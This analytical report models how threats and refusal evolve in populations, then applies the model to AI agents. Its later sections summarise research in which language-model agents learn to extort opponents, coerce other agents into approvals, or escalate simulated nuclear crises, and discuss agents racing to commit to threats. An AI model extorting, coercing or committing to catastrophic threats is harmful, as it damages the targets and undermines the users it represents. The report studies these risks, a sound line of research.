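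The number of carried-out threats also depends on how common blind committers are at the start. If they make up half of all threateners, each target suffers 6.9 carried-out threats before blind committers disappear, or 46 if they make up 99%. Haldane used a starting share of one in 10,000 for the better gene. If abstainers were that rare at the start, each target would suffer 92 carried-out threats and lose 55 years' income. Targets who begin to refuse while blind committers are still uncommon avoid most of this harm.

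All these figures assume that a loss of 0.1 lowers a type's growth rate by 0.1. If the same loss lowers threateners' growth rate by only 0.05, they take twice as long to decline and targets suffer twice as many carried-out threats.

There is also a limit to how fast selection can work. Matheson and colleagues note that selective deaths have to come out of a finite surplus of offspring. Haldane guessed that at most 10% of deaths could be selective, but Matheson's group found a much higher proportion in experimental data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small plant. Among threateners with fixed dispositions, the limit depends on how quickly they leave. Suppose 10% of them leave in each unit of time for reasons unrelated to their losses, and an abstainer takes every empty place. Each target then suffers about two carried-out threats, no matter how much the blind committers lose. Only something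 that removes blind committers because of what they did, such as prison, can lower that number.

### When new blind committers keep arriving

So far nobody has become a blind committer after refusal began. Suppose instead that in each unit of time a small fraction μ of threateners, chosen at random, give up their places to new blind committers. Then

db/dt = −cb(1 − b) + μ(1 − b)

and the share stops falling when b = μ/c. This is the residue. If one threatener in 1,000 makes way for a blind committer per unit of time, so that μ = 0.001, the residue is 1%.

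The formula multiplies how often blind committers arrive by how long they last. Each newcomer and its copiers together carry out ten threats on average before the line dies out. Over those ten threats, the committers lose 1 in total and their targets lose 6. Among 100 threateners, a new blind committer arrives every ten units of time, so on average one is present at any time.

| Newcomers per unit of time (μ) | Residue if c = 0.01 | Residue if c = 0.1 | Residue if c = 0.5 |
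|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10% | 2% |

When newcomers arrive as fast as selection can remove them, as in the bottom left corner, blind committers take over even though every target refuses.

With a residue of 1%, each target suffers one carried-out threat per 100 units of time and loses an average of only 0.006 per unit, compared with 0.2 if all targets complied. This loss continues indefinitely, however, and after about 220 units it adds up to as much as targets lost during the initial decline.

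At the residue, threateners each lose 0.001 per unit of time, which equals μ and again does not depend on c. The same result holds for harmful mutations in genetics. As *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* recounts, Haldane and Hermann Muller found that harmful mutations in a gene lower a population's average fitness by twice the mutation rate, however harmful they are. The rate is doubled because each individual carries two copies of the gene.

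New blind committers can appear when people misjudge the situation and threaten those who will never pay. In biology, a mutation could have the same effect. Inexperience is another source. Besides players who misread a game, Gale and colleagues describe populations in which novices with arbitrary strategies replace members who die, leave or experiment. If novices replace 2% of threateners in each unit of time and 5% of novices are blind committers, the residue is about 0.8%. It is slightly below 1% because this turnover also removes some existing blind committers.

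Blind committers may also move in from places where threats still succeed. If everyone complies in a neighboring town, all its threateners will eventually be blind committers. If they took over 0.5% of the places in the refusing town per unit of time, the residue there would be 5%. The refusers can't reduce this inflow by refusing more firmly, because their neighbors' payments sustain it.

Someone may also create blind committers on purpose, for instance by raising a child to avenge every slight. If everyone refuses threats, creators who want the proceeds lose their motive and should stop creating them, but creators who want the targets hurt have no reason to stop.

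### When refusal withstands the residue

A residue gives individual targets a reason to comply, because refusing a blind committer loses h − v more than complying does. Responsive threateners give them a reason to refuse, because refusing saves v. If s is the share of responsive threateners among all threateners, refusal pays when

(h − v)b < vs

With the usual values, this condition requires responsive threateners to be more than twice as common as blind committers, which is equivalent to the earlier limit of one third. If the residue is 1%, s must exceed 2%. If the threatened harm were 2 instead of 0.6, s would have to exceed 9%.

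Responsive threateners also die out without newcomers, but they last five times as long as blind committers, so an inflow of 0.0004 per unit of time is enough to keep their share at 2%.

Without responsive threateners, refusal declines very slowly. If 99% of targets refuse at the start and μ is 0.001, a refuser initially loses only about 0.004 more per unit of time than a complier. The refusal share then takes roughly 700 units to drop to two thirds, where blind commitment becomes profitable again. The decline speeds up towards the end, because every new complier helps blind committers last longer. If the refusal share starts at 95%, it reaches two thirds in roughly half the time.

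### When people copy without comparing

Blind committers disappear under any process in which types with higher payoffs always grow faster, not just under the replicator equation. This follows from a general result that Hofbauer and Sigmund report. But under some plausible ways of copying others, types with higher payoffs don't always grow faster.

*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) gives an example in which people who are considering a change keep meeting others until they find someone who behaves differently or reach a maximum number of tries. Members of a common type need the extra tries more often than members of a rare type, so the common type loses members more readily than its payoff alone would suggest. In the version that is simplest to calculate, people who find a different behavior adopt it with a probability proportional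 to what it earns, regardless of what they already earn.

With two tries, a behavior that always earns less than its rival survives if it earns more than half as much. Its final share is about 20% when it earns two thirds as much and 33% when it earns 80% as much. In this report's opening example, abstainers earned 20 a round from honest work, and blind committers earned 15 when every target refused. By the same formula, about 29% of threateners would remain blind committers permanently, even if no newcomers arrived.

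Inferior behavior can't survive in a population of two types if people switch only to behavior with a higher payoff than their own. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that it can survive under this rule, but only in more complicated games where the share of people following each behavior keeps cycling. How long blind commitment lasts may therefore depend on what onlookers can see. An extortionist's car is easier to notice than his losses, and a young man who admires the car may never compare the extortionist's income with his own.

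Blind committers can also persist when threateners copy the majority. If most threateners are already blind committers and lose little by carrying out threats, conformity can outweigh the difference in payoff and lead the remaining threateners to become blind committers too.

### When carrying out threats costs nothing, or pays

If threateners lose nothing by carrying out a threat, universal refusal does not reduce the share of blind committers. Publishing a secret, for example, may take the threatener only a moment. If blind committers start at 20% of threateners, they stay at 20%, and each target suffers a carried-out threat every five units of time. If novices keep replacing older threateners, the blind share moves towards the proportion of blind committers among novices.

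Abstainers can hold their share only if no targets comply. With c = 0, blind commitment and abstaining do equally well against refusers, so a single complier makes blind commitment better. If 1% of targets comply, blind committers gain 0.002 more than abstainers per encounter, and their share grows from 20% to 50% in about 690 units of time. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) mentions the general pattern, in which a strategy may survive if it does worse only against a behavior that itself dies out.

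If carrying out threats is rewarding, refusal makes blind committers spread. With a gain of 0.02 per carried-out threat, their share would rise from 20% to 50% in about 70 units of time and eventually approach 100%. Such agents, like the hostage-takers who kill for publicity, aren't strictly threateners, but their targets may not be able to tell them apart from threateners. If the reward comes only from frightening other targets into complying, it would disappear once everyone refuses.

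Competition can also make it rewarding to harm others. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that when indiscriminate harm spreads in small populations, it does so because it directly benefits whoever causes it, so they call it selfish rather than spiteful. In the threat model, if the group has fewer than seven members, a blind committer that competes with its targets gets ahead by hurting those who refuse.

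### When someone else pays

A sponsor, such as a gang leader or a government, may cover a blind committer's losses. If the sponsor covers 90% of them, the committer's own loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With μ = 0.001, the residue rises from 1% to 10%. If the sponsor covers everything, the committer loses nothing by carrying out threats, and selection against blind committers stops.

A sponsor who supports 100 blind committers when everyone refuses loses 10 per unit of time and gets nothing back. Sponsors who extort for profit will run out of money or give up, so selection acts on sponsors rather than on the people they hire. A sponsor with income from oil or drugs, or with political aims, can keep paying for much longer.

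Targets who comply elsewhere can sustain blind committers in the same way. Suppose everybody in one town refuses, but the blind committers who visit it also make threats in a second town, where everybody complies. If they make 20% of their threats in the second town, their average loss per threat is 0.04 instead of 0.1, and the residue is 2.5%. At 30%, the average loss is 0.01 and the residue is 10%. Above one third, they gain on average and multiply. The compliers then lose money, the refusers suffer the harm, and the number of blind committers depends on both towns' policies.

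### Rare threats and catastrophic harm

A low rate of carried-out threats does little harm only if each threat does limited damage. At a residue of 1%, targets lose an average of 0.006 per unit of time when h is 0.6, but they would lose 0.6 if h were 60. In this model, once a carried-out threat costs the target more than 20 years' income, a 1% residue under universal refusal does more harm on average than universal compliance, which takes 0.2 from everyone per unit of time. This comparison understates the harm of compliance, because threateners who could do that much damage would presumably demand more than 0.2.

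Larger harm doesn't necessarily raise the average loss if the threatener also loses more by causing it. The average loss at the residue is hμ/c, so it stays the same if h and c both become ten times as large. Threats are then carried out a tenth as often, but each victim suffers ten times the harm.

When the harm is death, the right measure is a target's chance of survival, not the average loss. If blind committers started at 20% of threateners, only 11% of the original targets would survive the decline in blind committers. If the threatener's cost of killing someone, c, were 1 instead of 0.1, 80% would survive. With a residue of 1% blind committers, a target would have a 37% chance of surviving for 100 units of time. Reducing the risk of death over that period to 1% would require a residue of about 0.01%. At c = 0.1, that corresponds to one new blind committer per 100,000 threateners per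 unit of time.

Some threats, such as poisoning a town's only reservoir, could ruin everybody at once. Selection doesn't protect against these, because it makes blind committers rarer only after they have carried out threats, when everybody would already be ruined. With 100 threateners and the usual inflow, a new blind committer arrives about every ten units of time and carries out its threat at its first refusal, however much it loses by doing so. The town's safety depends on how often blind committers arrive and on whether anyone can stop them after a refusal.

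## What carries over to populations of AI agents?

AI agents are programs, often built on language models, that act for people and companies and increasingly deal with one another. Some kinds become common and others disappear, even though agents have no offspring, so parts of the threat model apply to them. The main differences are that a developer can change many copies of an agent at once, and that the person who profits from a threat may not be the one who loses when it fails.

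### What takes the place of reproduction

Training is the closest equivalent of selection. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a developer trains a negotiating agent in simulated disputes and rewards it for keeping its losses small. In the threat model, refusers lose less than compliers when blind committers make up less than a third of active threateners. The developer decides how many blind committers appear in the simulations, so the same training method can produce agents that refuse or agents that comply. An agent that learned to refuse may meet a different mix of threateners once deployed.

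Users and developers then choose among the trained agents. A user whose agent refuses a blind committer loses 0.6 and may well switch to an agent that would have given in, because any resulting fall in threats mostly helps other people. Developers may copy a rival's successful agent, and agents can imitate each other's tactics. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may start with human habits, including a readiness to pay ransoms.

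It is unclear whether any of this favors agents that reason as *Functional Decision Theory* recommends. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni points out that an agent with a more conventional way of reasoning can commit in advance to resist exploitation and do just as well. Agents trained against different opponents may also bargain differently, even if all are highly capable.

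### One policy in many copies

People decide one by one whether to refuse threats, but a single update lets a developer change how every copy of an agent responds. Suppose 10% of targets refuse and 35% of active threateners are blind committers. In the tipping-point model, this population moves toward general compliance. Then a developer whose agent acts for 40% of targets updates it to refuse every threat. As long as the developer keeps this policy and its users, refusal can't fall below 40%. Blind committers do worse than responsive threateners whenever more than 20% of targets refuse, so their share declines. At first the developer's users lose slightly more than compliers, 0.21 per encounter compared with 0.20, but refusing becomes the better choice once the blind share drops below a third.

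An update can also undo widespread refusal. In the earlier example with only blind committers and abstainers, it took six waves of newcomers to erode a 95% refusal share. If a developer whose agents make up 40% of all targets switches them from refusing to complying, refusal drops to 55% at once, well below the 67% needed to make blind commitment unprofitable.

Sharing one policy also changes who benefits from refusal. In the earlier example, one target among 1,000 gained overall by refusing a blind committer only if the refusal prevented more than 2,000 later threats. A developer whose agent acts for 400 of those targets gains overall if each refusal prevents more than five later threats, provided the developer cares about all its users' losses. Large developers therefore have much more reason to choose refusal than individual users do.

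Copies are also easier to judge, because a threatener who can use the same agent as the target can test how it responds before making a threat. If this lowers the loss from judging a target from 0.02 to 0.002, responsive threateners overtake blind committers once 2% of targets refuse, rather than 20%, and remain profitable until 99% refuse. But a threatener can use the same tests to search for wording that makes the agent give in, and that wording may work on every copy.

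### When the agent pays and the designer collects

A human blind committer usually bears at least part of the loss when a threat fails. The designer of an AI agent can leave the whole loss to the agent and still collect the payments when threats succeed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that binding commitments can help agents trust one another, but also let them make credible threats and shift risks to others.

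Suppose an agent loses 0.1 by carrying out a threat, because the authorities shut it down, but its designer loses only 0.01 by replacing it. The designer then profits until more than 95% of targets refuse, compared with 67% if the designer bore the agent's full loss. Shutting down failed agents doesn't make blind committers rarer if the designer replaces each one with a copy, so selection has to act on designers, as it does on sponsors. A designer who tracks gains and losses may give up after a few failures, much faster than selection among agents would work.

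*Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* distinguishes between changing how targets respond and influencing potential threateners. It treats the two as comparably important, at least at first sight, because every carried-out threat involves both a threatener and a target. Making designers pay damages would be one way to influence threateners. In the example, damages of 0.09 for each carried-out threat would bring the designer's limit back down to 67% refusal.

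### Racing to commit

In Kokotajlo's commitment races, agents consider only the future consequences of their actions. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in themselves when a threat is credible. Once such an agent learns what others have committed to, it will adapt to them, so it gains by committing before then, which may make them adapt to it instead. The advantage depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act.

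An agent that joins this race chooses to be a blind committer. It avoids finding out whether a particular target will refuse, because it might then back down. Everyone would benefit from learning more before committing, but each agent gains by committing a little earlier, when it knows less.

Refusers can race as well. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both commit to punish bullies severely, but use different formulas to decide what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 10 units, and the second AI can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each AI commits to the formula that favors it, together they demand 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

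Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might be different. An AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that the commitment was real. Some AIs might be harder to retaliate against. An AI might also give in more readily if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of its weakness.

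If the first threat is catastrophic, selection has no time to work. DiGiovanni adds that an AI could become powerful enough to enter a dispute with stakes that high before it was good at bargaining. Training could supply practice encounters, but they would help only if developers had foreseen roughly what the real encounter would be like.

### Can agents commit before they look?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that superintelligent AIs would not need to rush. It concerns agents that may never meet but can simulate one another in enough detail to find out what the other would demand. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can put off looking and think for a long time first. The post proposes that the agent lock itself into refusing all threats and doing half as much harm in return as it suffers.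 A threatener that then looked at the agent would see nothing to gain from a threat.

In the threat model, such retaliation would take 0.3 from a blind committer, raising its loss from 0.1 to 0.4 per carried-out threat. If blind committers started at 20% of threateners and all targets refused and retaliated, the average target would suffer about 0.6 carried-out threats, instead of 2.2 without retaliation, before the blind committers disappeared. This assumes that the target loses nothing by retaliating.

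Two agents that both commit before looking can still clash. In the author's example, each demands 51% of a pie and destroys part of the other's share for taking too much. Each also punishes the other for punishing it, and both end up with 47%. By the same rule, they would get 35% each if both demanded 55%, and nothing if both demanded two thirds. The damage stays small only if the agents guess each other's demands well, which the author expected superintelligent agents to do.

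### Committers that formed in ignorance

Some agents might be too simple to bargain with. The post compares them to rocks. Its author at first dismissed the problem, arguing that a rock with any real power must have a more intelligent creator, and that targets would in effect be dealing with the creator.

Within days, the author saw a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. A target could refuse all threats except those from rocks that formed without regard to how it would respond. Giving in to these rocks would spare the target harm and, by definition, couldn't have encouraged them to form. But then an agent would win after all if it turned itself into a rock without knowing how the target would respond, and the commitment race might return.

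A commenter replied that refusal punishes the earlier decision to make an unfair demand, even if only a rock is left to receive it. A rock's creator might hide having made it, so that targets would think it was natural. But if most rocks had hidden creators, targets would learn to suspect every rock, and hiding would no longer help.

The threat model shows how common hidden creators must be before targets should refuse every rock. Suppose creators stop making rocks if all targets refuse, but natural rocks keep appearing. Refusers then meet only natural rocks and lose 0.6 to each, while compliers lose 0.2 to every rock, natural or created. Refusing is therefore better if compliance would attract more than two created rocks for each natural one, so that natural rocks would make up less than one third of the total. This is the same limit as before, with creators in place of responsive threateners.

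The commenter's reply therefore works if enough rocks have creators who care how targets respond. If nearly all rocks are natural, refusing them does more harm than good, and some will remain anyway as long as new ones keep arriving.

The author also wondered how refusal could influence creators too simple to simulate the target. One possible answer was that a complex mind may decide by simple rules, which a simpler mind can imagine. Creators in an evolving population don't need to imagine the target's rules, because they can see that earlier rocks brought their creators nothing.

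### Threateners can ignore refusal too

DiGiovanni objects to the idea that an agent can solve the problem by committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones. Such an agent expects others to adjust to its policy but doesn't adjust to theirs, to avoid being exploited. Others may reason the same way. A threatener may expect many targets to comply with a truly unconditional demand, and so commit to one without finding out what a given target will do.

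Threats can still be carried out when both sides know what they gain or lose on average. Suppose half of all targets refuse and 30% of active threateners are blind committers, so threats are carried out in 15% of encounters. A blind committer gains 0.05 per encounter, which is better than abstaining. A refuser loses 0.18 per encounter and a complier loses 0.20, so refusing is better than complying.

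Responsive threateners would earn 0.08 here, so selection would gradually favor them over blind committers. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore most serious for agents that have to commit before they have much experience of each other. Such agents may also have different expectations, which makes a clash more likely.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But an AI with values very different from ours might consider the possible gains worth the risk.

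### Tournaments between language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents compete, extort and respond to threats, but none of the experiments described here shows threateners spreading or dying out among targets that refuse.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025) came closest to an evolving population of this kind. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with 24 agents: two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases, and agents that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, either 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament.

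With a 75% chance of ending after each round, most matches lasted only one round. Google's model cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% and was gone by the third phase, even though it scored almost as much per move (2.17 points compared with 2.21). When the same two models played with a 25% chance of ending, none of the twelve types gained or lost copies. In a tournament with older models and the same 25% chance, only two types changed in number, by one copy each.

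These agents could cooperate or defect but couldn't make a demand backed by a threat. The closest thing to a committed threatener was Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. It grew from two copies to five in one tournament with a 10% chance of ending. Opponents discover its commitment only by triggering it, much like birds that discover a parasite's retaliation by throwing out an egg.

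In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in every phase. One remained at the end, whereas random players died out in the corresponding tournament without newcomers. A few blind committers would likewise survive because new ones would keep entering the population.

The researchers deliberately exaggerated selection in the tournaments. Between phases, they changed the number of copies of each type in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the numbers, and removed any surplus agents from the lowest-scoring type. Suppose this rule applied to the opening example with universal refusal, where 12 blind committers earn 15 and 12 abstainers earn 20. There would be 8 blind committers in the second phase, 3 in the third and none in the fourth. If shares grew in simple proportion to earnings, about 30% of threateners would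 still be blind committers in the fourth phase. The harsher rule would therefore make universal refusal appear to eliminate blind committers faster and more completely.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) reports simulations of a social dilemma in populations of 12 agents, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Each simulation ran until one attitude had taken over, with 100 runs for every combination of language model and prompt style. Aggression was the best response to a mostly aggressive population, so such populations were more likely to end up entirely aggressive. In the threat model, blind commitment and compliance reinforce each other in a similar way, but threateners and their targets belong to separate populations.

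Agents could also punish one another in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study. When the researchers didn't tell the language model how much each side would lose from punishment, defectors took over by the second round. When the punished agent lost 6 and the punisher lost 1, a punishing strategy took over instead. In the threat model, carrying out a threat also harms the target six times as much as the threatener, but the punishers in this study were enforcing cooperation, not extorting what others owned.

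### Learning agents that extort one another

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to extort their opponents in repeated games without being programmed to, using strategies of the kind Press and Dyson had found. The agents had trained with M-FOS, a method that rewards influencing how an opponent learns. Earlier agents that each learned independently had kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

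Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, examined how learning agents come to extort each other. They first trained an agent in matches of 100 rounds against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to identify what kind of opponent it faced and adapt during the match. They then stopped its training, so it still adapted within a match but no longer changed between matches, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating for a smaller share of the gains.

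When two of these extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other to become more cooperative. Agents that played half their matches against other learners and half against random fixed strategies also ended up cooperating. But agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or knew from the start what kind of opponent they had. Weis and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten different random starting points.

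The extortionists influenced each other because both still adapted during a match. A blind committer wouldn't adapt, so these results don't show that blind committers would make peace with refusers. The first agent could be extorted because it looked for the best response to whatever its opponent did, much as targets that give in after one punishment do. An agent that always defected would have made extortion pointless, but Weis and colleagues didn't test extortionists in a population of such agents.

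### How language models respond to threats

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests refusal more directly. One agent tries to coerce another into approving something the second agent has to assess. When the second agent rejected the request despite a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. These percentages cover only rejections, so they don't show how often the agents refused. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either in the second agent's first reply or after the first agent had also argued its case, so it is hard to tell how much the threats contributed.

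Some language models never made "do this or else" threats when they ran the coercing agent, while others did so almost every time. If many threateners used the same model, replacing it could therefore change the number of threats as suddenly as an update to targets can change the share that refuse.

Language models don't necessarily back down when an opponent carries out a threat. In the 21 simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model's opponent de-escalated after only 4 of 28 uses of nuclear weapons. But using the weapons often gained territory, which gave these models a reason to attack that a threatener, as defined here, would lack.

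Developers might also reduce the harm from threats that are carried out. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave agents a surrogate goal, an extra aim meant to draw threats away from what the user cares about. For example, an agent might take a threatener's threat to burn $100 of its own money as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the user loses nothing.

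The researchers wrote 101 scenarios in which an agent could give in or not, and compared four ways of making it respond alike to ordinary threats and threats against a surrogate goal. A simple prompt did much worse than the best methods. The best method overall split the task into three steps. The language model first checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, then translates it into an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation without seeing the original.

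Surrogate goals protect users but don't make blind committers rarer, because an agent with such a goal gives in as often as before and threats stay just as profitable. A blind committer that doesn't know about the goal, or doesn't believe in it, will keep threatening the user's business. If one in ten did so, the user would lose an average of 0.06 per refusal instead of 0.6. But a surrogate goal does little to protect a user whose agent refuses every threat, because threateners then have no reason to switch to harmless threats against the surrogate goal.
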